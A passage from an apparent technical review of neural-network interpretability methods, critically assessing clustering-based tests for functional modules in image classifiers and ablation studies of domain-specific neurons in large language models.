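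Groups whose neurons are matched one by one can still differ in their combined effect. Suppose eight neurons are equally active and each pushes the next layer with a strength of 1. If they all push in the same direction, ablating them removes a signal of strength 8. If they push in perpendicular directions, ablating them removes only √8, or about 2.8. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) controls for this by matching the total signal instead of the number of features. It adds random features one at a time until ablating them would remove about as much signal as ablating the features under study. If the random neurons in the example pushed in perpendicular directions, it would take 64 of them to match the eight that push in the same direction.

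I doubt that matching random groups on total signal is always the right comparison for modules. One might expect neurons that share a job to act in the same direction, so this matching can remove the difference a researcher is looking for. If a group beats random groups of the same size but not random groups with the same total signal, it may be eight copies of one detector or a real module. Reporting both comparisons would be more informative than choosing one.

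#### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they did not correct for the number of tests, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results in which several popular methods produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests fixes only the easy cases. In harder cases, the effect is larger than chance but just as large in a random network.

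A comparison with random groups from the same trained network can't show whether the difference in scores depends on training. For example, neurons with correlated activations may get high visualisation scores even if the weights are random, so groups from activation clustering could outscore random groups in an untrained network. Running the whole analysis on untrained copies of the network would show how much of the difference comes from the clustering method and the network's design.

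Wilam's figures suggest that this baseline can be surprisingly high. He measured each neuron's response to a piece of Python twice, using two separately drawn sets of prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two measurements agreed at about 0.98 in trained versions of the model and about 0.71 in two untrained versions. Someone who found 0.71 in a trained model might easily mistake it for evidence of learning.

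This control is much less useful for importance. An untrained classifier with ten classes is right about 10% of the time, so ablation can barely lower its accuracy. A partly trained network would be a better comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this option and others, such as randomising a single block of a trained network, which would help show whether a finding depends on what that block has learned. The paper calls passing such tests "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may still fit a trained network equally well.

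#### Random circuits

Researchers who study circuits must also decide what to compare them with. A circuit is a set of components in a model, and some of the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones, built by following random paths from the model's input to its output.

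Unlike the Fisher statistic, their test evaluates each circuit separately. It tests whether the circuit would beat at least 90% of all random circuits, not just those in the sample. A circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 sampled circuits to pass at the 0.05 level. The same test would work for a single candidate group of neurons.

Shi and colleagues found that the result of the comparison can depend on where the random circuits come from. Knocking out each of four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained language models did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could use any part of the model, including the circuit under study, one of the four no longer passed the test. That one completes the descriptions of variables in Python code. Excluding a candidate group's own neurons from the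 draw would likewise make the test easier to pass, especially for large groups.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with larger random ones. For two of the four circuits, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, which should not happen if damage measures importance. This occurred when they replaced the knocked-out activations with ones from an altered sentence, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

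A circuit can also do well on these tests while containing unnecessary parts. One of the circuits completes sentences in which a war that began in, say, 1973 must end in a later year. It passed both versions of the knockout test, but Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it a worse match for the full model. They test for unnecessary parts by adding a random path to a circuit and measuring how much removing that path matters. If removing an original connection matters no more than that, the connection is probably unnecessary. A similar test could help find the boundary of a group of neurons by adding a few random neurons to the group and checking whether each original member contributes more than they do.

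#### Repeated searches

A group could also beat random groups and still be only one of many that would. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five language models for the circuit that copies a token from earlier in the text. They searched separately for common and rare tokens, with three runs per condition, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but connections from one frequency band also worked for the others, which suggests that the models had not specialised by frequency. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

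Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections each time. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small models in which two rules relied on different components. In those models, the circuits did differ in what they computed.

Some searches do find stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search three times on different examples in each of four models, and the resulting circuits shared between 80% and 100% of their combined connections. These circuits also scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random ones on a measure of how well they reproduced the full model's behaviour. Since stability varies so much between tasks, a researcher who clusters neurons would have to measure it, for example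 by clustering again with a different random seed or a different sample of images and keeping the groups that reappear.

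## What the tests found in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues tested the two proxies on six image classifiers, none of which had been trained to be modular. They used only the simplest of these controls, random groups of the same size from the same layer. They trained three of the classifiers themselves, making five copies of each. A multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a convolutional network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and both labelled at least 97.6% of the test images correctly. The third was a version of VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 82.8% to 86.6%. The other three classifiers, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18, came already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

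### From a network to candidate groups

To find candidate groups, the team first turned each network into a graph whose points are neurons and whose links each have a strength. The perceptron graphs include the input and output neurons, while the graphs of the convolutional networks include only the channels of the convolutional layers.

The team measured the strength of a link in two ways. The first uses the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. Two channels are connected by a small grid of weights, so the team added up the absolute values in the grid. This method needs no images, but it ignores signs, so it can make unrelated neurons look the same. For example, a neuron with weights of 3 and 3 from two inputs responds to their sum, and one with weights of 3 and −3 responds to their difference, but the method gives their links the same strengths.

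The second method builds an activation graph, which links neurons by the squared Spearman correlation between their activations on a set of validation images. Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two neurons rank the images. If one neuron has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four photographs and another has 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their Spearman correlation is 1, while their ordinary correlation is about 0.82. Hod and colleagues preferred Spearman correlation because they saw no reason to expect linear relationships between neurons. Squaring makes a correlation of −0.9 count as much as one of 0.9 and shrinks weak correlations, so that 0.3 becomes 0.09. Unlike the weight graph, which links only neurons in adjacent layers, the activation graph can link any two neurons.

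The next step is to divide the graph into k clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division does this:

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b_1}{v_1} + \frac{b_2}{v_2} + \cdots + \frac{b_k}{v_k}\right)$$

Here b_i is the total strength of the links between cluster i and the rest of the graph. The cluster's volume, v_i, is the sum of each member neuron's link strengths, so a link between two members counts twice. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated.

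Suppose one layer has two wheel neurons and two fur neurons, and the next has a vehicle neuron and an animal neuron. Each wheel neuron has a weight of 4 to the vehicle neuron and −1 to the animal neuron, and each fur neuron has the reverse. If one cluster contains the wheel neurons and the vehicle neuron and the other contains the rest, each cluster has a volume of 20, and the weights between them add up to 4 in absolute value. The n-cut is ½(4/20 + 4/20) = 0.2. It would be 0.5 if each cluster instead had one wheel neuron and one fur neuron, and 1 if each layer were its own cluster. The two wheel neurons belong together, even though they have no link to each other, because both connect strongly to the vehicle neuron.

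Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large graph. Normalised spectral clustering finds an approximate answer. It puts the link strengths in a matrix A and the total strength of each neuron's links on the diagonal of a matrix D, and solves

$$(D - A)u = \lambda D u$$

for the k solutions with the smallest values of λ. Each solution u gives every neuron one number, so each neuron ends up with k coordinates. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups neurons with similar coordinates. In the example, the first solution gives every neuron a 1. The second gives a 1 to the wheel and vehicle neurons and −1 to the fur and animal neurons, which makes the two clusters obvious.

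Hod and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, to 16 for the networks they trained and to 32 for the ImageNet networks. The algorithm returns that many clusters whether or not the network has any natural divisions.

Clusters can span several layers, and different layers tend to represent different things, so the team split each cluster by layer. In the example, this gives two candidate groups, the wheel pair and the fur pair. The vehicle neuron and the animal neuron each end up alone, and the team excluded single neurons.

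The team also clustered each layer separately, using only its links to adjacent layers. It gave each layer as many clusters as the network-wide clustering had produced there. Combining the two kinds of link with the two scopes, whole network and single layer, produced four partitionings of every network.

### The main results

The table below gives the Fisher statistics from the 2022 revision. Each cell lists results for the four partitionings in this order: weights across the network, weights by layer, activations across the network and activations by layer. A partition no different from random should score about 0.98. Bold figures are significant after correction for multiple tests.

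| Network | Importance | Class-wise range | Visualisation score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | **2.13, 2.05, 1.46, 1.69** | 0.91, 0.91, 1.00, 1.03 | **1.32, 1.21, 1.34, 1.36** | 0.92, **1.23, 1.15, 1.12** |
| Convolutional, MNIST | **1.29**, 1.10, **1.73, 1.46** | 0.84, 0.94, 0.70, 0.92 | 1.10, 1.02, 1.09, 1.05 | 0.93, 0.99, 0.90, 0.98 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | **1.50, 1.15, 1.40, 1.56** | **2.12, 1.27**, 0.97, 1.03 | **1.46**, 1.00, **2.34, 2.67** | 0.99, 0.97, 1.08, **1.12** |
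| VGG-16, ImageNet | **2.54, 2.15, 1.89, 1.66** | 0.49, 0.56, 0.63, 0.70 | **1.72, 1.90, 1.83, 1.85** | 1.19, 1.06, 1.07, 0.98 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | No result | No result | **1.91, 2.23, 1.87, 2.01** | 1.03, 1.00, 1.10, 0.98 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | **1.42, 1.29, 1.30, 1.31** | 1.13, 0.99, 0.92, 0.96 | No result | No result |

Importance was significant in 19 of 20 conditions and the visualisation score in 15. The two measures of coherence with output classes were significant much less often, class-wise range in 2 conditions and output entropy in 4.

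For someone screening a network, a rough calculation can convert these statistics into the share of candidate groups that stand out. Suppose that a share f of the candidate groups always beat all 19 of their random groups, and that the rest behave like random groups. A group that ranks first contributes 3.69 to the Fisher statistic, so the statistic's expected value is 0.98 + 2.71f. A statistic of 1.15 would then mean that about 6% of the groups stand out, and 2.54 would mean about 58%. For importance in ResNet18, the share is 11% to 16%. The real distributions are surely less simple, but significant results evidently can reflect anything from a few unusual groups to more than half of them.

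The effect measures, which compare scores with the random average, are less favourable. The next table lists them in the same order for the two measures that did well. Bold here marks values more than two standard errors above 1.

| Network | Importance | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | **1.12**, 1.06, 0.88, 0.93 | 1.00, **1.02, 1.02, 1.03** |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.84, 0.81, 1.08, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.93, 0.93 |
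| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68, 0.81, 0.93, 0.96 | 0.87, **1.01, 1.33, 1.38** |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | **1.21, 1.17, 1.13, 1.06** | **1.04, 1.08, 1.07, 1.06** |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | No result | **1.06, 1.10, 1.05, 1.08** |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 | No result |

### Importance

The effect measure for importance was clearly above 1 in only 5 of the 20 conditions, and 4 of those were partitionings of a single network, VGG-16. It was clearly below 1 in 6 others. In most of these networks, clustering found some groups that mattered more than random ones, but the typical group mattered about as much as a random one or less. The effect measure is biased downwards, so values below 1 do not show that the groups are unimportant. Such values are also expected if clustering merely separated strong neurons from weak ones.

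That explanation works less well for VGG-16. If every group in a layer were the same size and the damage from removing individual neurons added up, sorting the neurons by strength could not raise the effect measure above 1. Removing some groups would cause more damage than average, but removing others would cause correspondingly less, and the measure gives more weight to the shortfalls. Yet all four partitionings of VGG-16 scored above 1. If removing each group caused r times as much damage as removing a random one, the effect measure would be 2r/(r + 1). Under that assumption, the VGG-16 scores correspond to 13% to 52% more damage than random groups.

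Either the group sizes, which vary, are responsible, or removing these neurons together does more damage than their separate importances would suggest. The second explanation would be more interesting, because it could mean that the clustering had found neurons that work together. But the same effect would appear if the neurons were copies of one another, since removing a random group usually leaves some of the copies in place.

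These results also come from one trained copy of VGG-16, so they don't show whether another training run would give the same pattern. The revision slightly changed the 2021 figures for VGG-16 and ResNet18, but not which results are significant.

### Coherence

The visualisation scores are more consistent. Their effect measure was clearly above 1 in 14 of 20 conditions, but many of the differences are small. In the perceptrons, the scores in the three clear results were only about 4% to 5% higher than those of random groups, and in the ImageNet networks the difference was about 9% to 22%. Only the activation-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network scored much higher, at roughly twice the level of random groups.

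The convolutional network trained on MNIST is an exception. None of its four visualisation results was significant. Its activation-based groups were on average harder to excite than random groups, which is odd because one would expect channels with correlated activations to be easier to excite together. But three of the network's four partitionings had significant importance.

Only three of the six networks, the perceptron and the two versions of VGG-16, have significant results for both importance and visualisation scores. The MNIST convolutional network has no significant visualisation score, VGG-19 has no ablation results, and ResNet18 has no visualisation results. VGG-16 is the only ImageNet network that had both kinds of test. The results therefore don't support the conclusion by Hod and colleagues, repeated in Filan's thesis, that both kinds of score gave evidence of specialised groups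 "in each network".

Even in those three networks, the important groups may not be the coherent ones, because the Fisher statistic summarises a whole partition for one measure at a time. By the rough calculation above, 19% of the groups from network-wide weight clustering stand out for importance in the CIFAR-10 network, and 18% for the visualisation score. These could be the same groups or entirely different ones. For VGG-16, partitioned the same way, the figures are 58% and 27%, which also allows for no overlap. Since a functional module should be both important and coherent, a count of groups that score high on both would have been more useful than either result alone, and the team had already made the measurements needed for it.

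#### Output classes

Hod and colleagues interpret the weak results for class-wise range and output entropy as evidence that the groups perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. This is reasonable, since a group that detects wheels or edges should be useful for many classes. The clearest case is VGG-16, whose Fisher statistics for class-wise range are far below 0.98, so removing a candidate group usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. Many of these groups caused unusually heavy damage when removed, which normally widens the range, but their range was still narrow. They seem to do something that most classes depend on, which could be detecting common textures or, less interestingly, setting the scale of the activations.

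Four results for output entropy were significant, but only two of them have an effect measure clearly on the coherent side of 1. The measure is 0.93 both for the perceptrons' groups from clustering weights by layer and for the CIFAR-10 network's groups from clustering activations by layer. Another of the four has a p value of 0.025, exactly at the threshold.

Both significant results for class-wise range come from weight-based partitionings of the CIFAR-10 network, and the stronger one is hard to interpret. Its Fisher statistic is 2.12, which means that many groups ranked near the top, but its effect measure is 0.41, the lowest of the main results. A group that ranks first scores at least as high as the average of its random groups, so it should contribute at least 1 to the effect measure. Therefore, at most about 41% of the groups can have ranked first. If that many did, the rest must have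 had a range of almost zero while still ranking slightly better than chance.

Ties could explain this. Suppose removing a group of inactive channels changes nothing, and neither does removing 17 of its 19 random groups, while the other two affect some classes. The group's range is zero, so it contributes nothing to the effect measure. But if the software resolves ties in the group's favour, the group ranks third, which contributes 2.08 to the Fisher statistic. A partition full of such groups would look highly significant without containing anything specialised. This is speculation, but someone could check it in the public code. Ties might also have inflated the importance result for the same partition, which has an effect measure of only 0.68.

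### Weights and activations

The choice of partitioning method mattered less than Hod and colleagues expected. Clustering by weights uses no information about how the network behaves, and clustering one layer at a time ignores most of the network, but neither consistently produced worse groups. For importance, the average Fisher statistic across the five tested networks was 1.78 for network-wide weight clustering and between 1.54 and 1.56 for the other three methods. For the visualisation score, activation-based clustering did better on average, but only because of the CIFAR-10 network. Without that network, all four averages lie between 1.51 and 1.59.

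The weights alone are enough to propose groups that beat random ones, which may be the study's most useful result for someone who wants to screen a network. A researcher could divide the network into groups before running it on any images, and would need images only for the tests.

### The redundancy objection

Some of the high scores may arise because clustering tends to group near-identical neurons together. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think this redundancy doesn't fully explain their results.

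Clustering by activations should pick up redundant neurons more readily than clustering by weights, so if redundancy explained the high scores, activation-based groups should do better. The importance results show the opposite in the perceptrons and VGG-16, where the weight-based groups have higher Fisher statistics. But for the visualisation score in the CIFAR-10 network, the activation-based groups scored 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the weight-based groups. This result, the largest sign of coherence in the study, fits the pattern that redundancy predicts.

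Similar scores wouldn't be conclusive, because clustering by weights will also tend to group copies of a neuron, which have links of the same strength to the same neighbours. The comparison would be conclusive only if weight-based groups contained few copies, and the results don't show how many they contain.

For the second argument, the team trained more VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several neurons, since any one may be switched off. L2 regularisation encourages each neuron to draw on many neurons in the previous layer. Networks trained without either should therefore be less redundant. Hod and colleagues report that these networks scored higher on importance and coherence "in many instances", and conclude that the measures detect more than redundancy.

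The published numbers can't support this as they stand. One table gives the ablation results for the unregularised networks and another gives the visualisation results, but the two tables contain the same figures. For example, the Fisher statistics 1.27, 0.94, 1.48 and 1.76 appear as both importance and visualisation scores. Two different experiments would not produce identical results for every partitioning, so at least one set must be a misprint. Filan's thesis repeats the figures two years later. Its captions also refer to values of k that are not in the tables, so someone probably copied text from another table.

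The figures look more like visualisation results. Their standard errors for the first measure range from 0.003 to 0.007. In the regularised networks, the standard errors are 0.004 to 0.011 for the visualisation score, but 0.030 to 0.066 for importance. For the second measure, the effect measures are all between 0.99 and 1.08, which is typical of output entropy, whereas the effect measure for class-wise range was below 0.9 in every test of the other networks the team trained.

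If that is right, the visualisation scores point the other way:

| Partitioning | Fisher statistic, regularised | Fisher statistic, unregularised | Effect measure, regularised | Effect measure, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, network | 1.46 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Weights, layer | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Activations, network | 2.34 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Activations, layer | 2.67 | 1.76 | 1.38 | 1.05 |

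Without dropout and L2 regularisation, the Fisher statistic falls for every partitioning. For the activation-based groups, the difference from random groups shrinks from around 100% to between 7% and 10%. If removing dropout and L2 regularisation reduced redundancy, then redundancy probably caused most of the unusually high coherence in the CIFAR-10 network. It did not cause all of it, because the statistics of 1.48 and 1.76 are still well above 0.98.

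If the figures are instead the real ablation results, they give the team's argument some support. The effect measure for importance is higher without regularisation in all four partitionings, although the Fisher statistic is higher in only two. In that case, the visualisation results would be missing.

A difference in accuracy also weakens the comparison under either reading. The unregularised networks had accuracies of 90.3% to 90.9%, at least 3.7 percentage points higher than any of the regularised ones, so the two sets of networks differ in more than their redundancy. A more direct test would merge each set of nearly perfectly correlated neurons in the same layer into one neuron, then repeat the comparison with random groups. If the scores stayed high, copies could not be responsible for them.

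### The number of clusters

The team repeated its tests on the regularised CIFAR-10 networks with k set to 8 and 12 as well as 16. Three of the four partitionings had significant importance and visualisation scores at every value of k. The fourth, which clustered weights by layer, had significant importance at k = 16 (p = 0.021) but not at k = 8 (p = 0.27) or k = 12 (p = 0.20), and its visualisation score was never significant.

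The average size of the effect also varied with k. For network-wide weight clustering, the effect measure fell from 0.91 at k = 8 to 0.68 at k = 16 for importance, and from 1.01 to 0.87 for the visualisation score. Hod and colleagues say that whether a result suggests specialisation is generally consistent across the three values of k, which is a fair description of the Fisher statistics.

However, 8 to 16 clusters is a narrow range. With at most 16, a layer of 512 channels has groups of at least 32 channels on average. If a network uses four channels to detect wheels, clustering at this scale will usually put them in a larger group whose scores depend mostly on the other channels. The results therefore provide little evidence about modules as small as this one. Testing them would take a much larger k, and more random groups to go with the larger number of candidates.

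### Clusters in the wiring

Spectral clustering divides any graph into k parts, so a partition can contain important groups even if the network's clusters are poorly separated. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper by the same team, therefore adds a statistical analysis of how clusterable the graph is. The paper brings together the team's earlier work on wiring and the two functional proxies, and describes image classifiers up to the size of the ImageNet networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized".

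Filan's thesis gives some idea of how closely the two properties are related. He compared the n-cut of trained networks with that of copies whose weights he shuffled within each layer. Perceptrons trained to classify images without L1 or L2 regularisation were reliably more clusterable than 98% of their shuffled copies, and so were the ImageNet networks. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 met this standard reliably only when trained with both dropout and pruning. The networks in the functional tests were not pruned.

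This partly matches the importance results. Weight-based groups had Fisher statistics above 2 in the perceptrons and VGG-16, but only 1.50 and 1.15 in the CIFAR-10 network. ResNet18 is an exception, because it is one of the clusterable ImageNet networks but its statistics were only 1.42 and 1.29. With so few designs, the match could easily be a coincidence.

Training networks to have separate clusters is a better test of whether separation leads to specialisation. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues did this in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* by adding a term to the training objective that discourages interaction between clusters. The trained models had well-separated clusters and formed smaller circuits, which should make them easier to study, but the clusters were no more specialised by task.

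## Checking the proxies against known sub-tasks and human judgement

Comparing a group with random groups can show that its scores are unusual, but not that it is a functional module. To check the proxies, a researcher needs to know already which groups are modules. The researcher can train a network on a task with obvious sub-tasks, find the neurons that perform each one, and see whether those neurons score high. Another option is to ask people which groups they understand and compare their answers with the scores.

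### Two digits in one image

The network in the section on coherence, which gives the last digit of the sum of two side-by-side digits, has the two obvious sub-tasks of reading the left digit and reading the right one. Hod and colleagues made its input images, which they call halves-MNIST, by squeezing handwritten digits to half their width.

These sub-tasks are most likely to occupy separate neurons early in the network. Hod and colleagues describe one way a perceptron could do the addition, once ten neurons indicate the left digit and ten others indicate the right. The next layer has 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. Each adds two of the incoming signals and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both of its digits are present. The neuron for 7 and 8 then connects to the answer 5. Every neuron in this layer depends on both halves of the image, so the layer has no separate left and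 right groups.

The team clustered the neurons in the first layer, which take their input directly from the pixels, and drew a picture of each cluster from its neurons' correlations with the pixels. Most of the pictures showed stronger correlations in one half of the image. The team compared each picture with those of four random groups and called the clusters "significantly more coherent", but gave no test statistic.

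A simple statistic would have been enough, such as |L − R|/(L + R), where L and R are the average strengths of the correlations in the left and right halves of a picture. It measures the preference for one half. A cluster with averages of 0.3 and 0.1 would score 0.5. A cluster no different from its four random groups would have the highest score of the five one time in five. The probability that ten independent clusters would all do so by chance is about one in 10 million.

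The pictures are also closely related to how the team made the clusters. Both kinds of clustering use the links between neurons and pixels, and the activation-based kind measures these links by squaring the correlations shown in the pictures, though it computes them on different images. Clustering therefore tends to group neurons that favour the same pixels, so it isn't surprising that the pictures show this.

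The pictures show that most first-layer neurons did not mix the two halves evenly, since clustering could not have produced them otherwise. The experiment is also a good illustration of what coherence means. But Hod and colleagues don't report importance, class-wise range, visualisation scores or output entropy for these groups of neurons, so we don't know whether their tests would have identified the groups.

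Importance would probably have been high. If ablating the left group made the network treat every left digit as a 3, the network would answer correctly only when the left digit really was a 3, about 10% of the time. Ablating the right group would do the same damage, and ablating a group that sets the scale of all activations might too, so overall accuracy can't be used to tell the three groups apart.

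### Double dissociation

A researcher could tell these groups apart by changing one digit at a time and checking whether the answer changes by the right amount. With the left group ablated, the network computes 3 plus the right digit. Its answers are usually wrong, but they still go up by 1 when the right digit does. Changing the left digit has no effect on them. The invented figures below show how often the answer changes by the right amount.

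| Ablated group | After a change to the left digit | After a change to the right digit | Accuracy on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Left digit | 0% | 95% | 10% |
| Right digit | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| Sets the scale of all activations | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The two middle rows form a double dissociation because ablating group A harms task A but not task B, while ablating group B harms task B but not task A. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. For example, damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair language and leave formal reasoning intact. A double dissociation would also require damage elsewhere that impairs reasoning and leaves language intact.

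One half of a double dissociation is weaker evidence than both halves together because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. If random damage typically lowers a network's accuracy by 20 percentage points on arithmetic but only 2 on grammar, almost any group of neurons will look like an arithmetic group. Fragility can't explain a double dissociation, because arithmetic would have to be more fragile than grammar in one experiment and less fragile in the other.

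Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two groups perform separate sub-tasks. Suppose a network scores photographs for "car" and "cat", and the evidence in a photograph adds 1 to the correct score. Group A always adds 2 to the car score, and group B always adds 2 to the cat score. A photograph of a car then scores 3 for "car" and 2 for "cat". If group A is set to zero, the scores become 1 and 2, so the network mislabels every car but still labels every cat correctly. Setting group B to zero has the reverse effect. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though neither group detects anything in the photograph. Mean ablation would reveal the problem, because replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing.

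### Masks for chosen functions

Csordás and colleagues studied tasks whose functions were known in advance, including computing two separate sums. They kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while the network still performs a chosen function. They associate the remaining weights with that function.

Removing the weights needed for the first sum ruined accuracy on that sum but did little or no damage to accuracy on the second. This is only half of a double dissociation, but it is unusually convincing because two sums of the same kind should be about equally easy to disrupt.

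These results show that networks can develop separate parts for known functions without being designed to. They don't directly test importance or coherence as Hod and colleagues use them, because the parts are sets of weights rather than neurons. Two sets of weights can share neurons, and ablating those neurons would damage both functions. Learning a mask is also a kind of training, so a masked network that still performs a function may do so differently from the intact network.

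A network trained to recognise both faces and objects might be a better test of the proxies. Han and colleagues report that Dobs and colleagues (2022) found that such networks split into two parts, one specialised for each task. A researcher could cluster the channels of such a network, measure the importance and coherence of each group, and check whether the groups that matter mainly for faces or mainly for objects score higher than the rest.

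### Four domains in language models

Han and colleagues looked for separation on a larger scale. The section on importance used their work to compare ablation methods, but they mainly asked whether language models divide their neurons among the same broad abilities as the human brain does. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning.

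Each problem has a partner with a different answer. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is". Han and colleagues score every neuron on each pair:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here z is the neuron's activation and m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it slightly increases m at a rate of 0.2 per unit, the neuron scores 0.4. A neuron that responds very differently to the two sentences but has no influence on the answer scores zero. The score therefore estimates how much m would change if the neuron received its activation from the partner problem.

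For each task, the team added up each neuron's scores over all the problems and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between every pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both selections by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

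For two selections of 2,000 neurons, these percentages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random selections of that size from 2 million neurons would share about two. So although the domains are distinct compared with one another, neurons important for one are still far more likely than average to be important for another.

#### Damage inside and outside a domain

The ablations go further by testing whether the neurons selected for one task matter for others. Han and colleagues ablated each task's neurons while the model worked on each of the other 45 tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

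| Domain | Its own neurons ablated, its own tasks | Its own neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the clearest case, since ablating language neurons hardly affects other tasks and ablating other neurons hardly affects language. In a permutation test that shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, the difference between the damage inside and outside the domain was significant in both directions for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, but in neither direction for social reasoning (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

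The study's main figures are average falls of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. The within-domain figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of same-domain tasks. Weighting each domain equally would lower it to 19.1 points. The table of per-model results gives averages of 23.5 and 2.7, probably because some models could not do every task well enough to be included. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain falls is large under all of these averages.

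The tasks within a domain are also less varied than their number suggests. The formal reasoning tasks include addition and subtraction with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words. Neurons that matter for one of these tasks should matter for the others even if the model has no general system for formal reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format. The team did find that arithmetic and code tasks share more neurons than, say, arithmetic and physical reasoning, which is better evidence for a broad domain than overlap among kinds of addition.

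#### Other explanations

Similar wording could produce some of this pattern, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and found that the groups matched their four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Grouping the prompts by meaning with SBERT, a model that represents whole sentences, scored only 0.39.

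They also predicted neuron overlap from both whether two tasks share a domain and how similar their prompts are. Sharing a domain still predicted overlap, but its coefficient was 0.14 when prompt similarity was measured with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with three simpler measures. Similar meaning seems to account for part of the overlap, and a better measure of it might account for more.

As another check, the team repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2-small, which is good at the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. The pattern was much weaker, and nearly disappeared when they left out the language tasks. This suggests that the prompts alone don't create the pattern. But GPT-2-small is hundreds of times smaller than the main models and had much less training, so those differences could also explain the weaker pattern.

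Han and colleagues describe no comparison with random neurons. Neurons from other domains partly serve as a control, and in one respect a stricter one, because the team selected the same number of them by the same method. If the selected neurons mostly set the scale of all activations, changing them would do as much damage outside their domain as inside it. A random control would still help explain the 2.5 points of damage across domains, which could come from neurons that several domains share or from changing any 2,000 neurons.

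The separation also depends on how many neurons are counted as part of a module. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% raised the average damage within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but also raised the damage to other domains from 2.0 to 16.6. The most specialised neurons are evidently at the top of the ranking, with no obvious cutoff for where a module ends.

#### What this means for the proxies

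This is good evidence that ablation can identify neurons that matter for one kind of task and not others. It does not directly support clustering first and testing afterwards, because Han and colleagues specified the functions and then searched for the neurons. The neurons they selected are also spread over many layers, whereas a candidate group is confined to one layer.

There is less evidence for coherence. Han and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected neurons by their responses, using the kind of contrast that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. The selected neurons mattered for language tasks, but the results for reasoning were mixed. Coherence is also based largely on responses, so it may be more useful for finding some functional modules than others.

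### Keeping a group instead of removing it

Ablation tests whether a group of neurons is necessary for a sub-task. A group is sufficient if the network can still perform the sub-task after the other neurons that might perform it are removed. If two groups can each detect wheels on their own, both are sufficient but neither is necessary. If only one group can detect wheels and it needs all its neurons to do so, half of that group is necessary but not sufficient. Testing for sufficiency could therefore identify redundant modules that have low importance scores, and rule out fragments of modules that have high ones.

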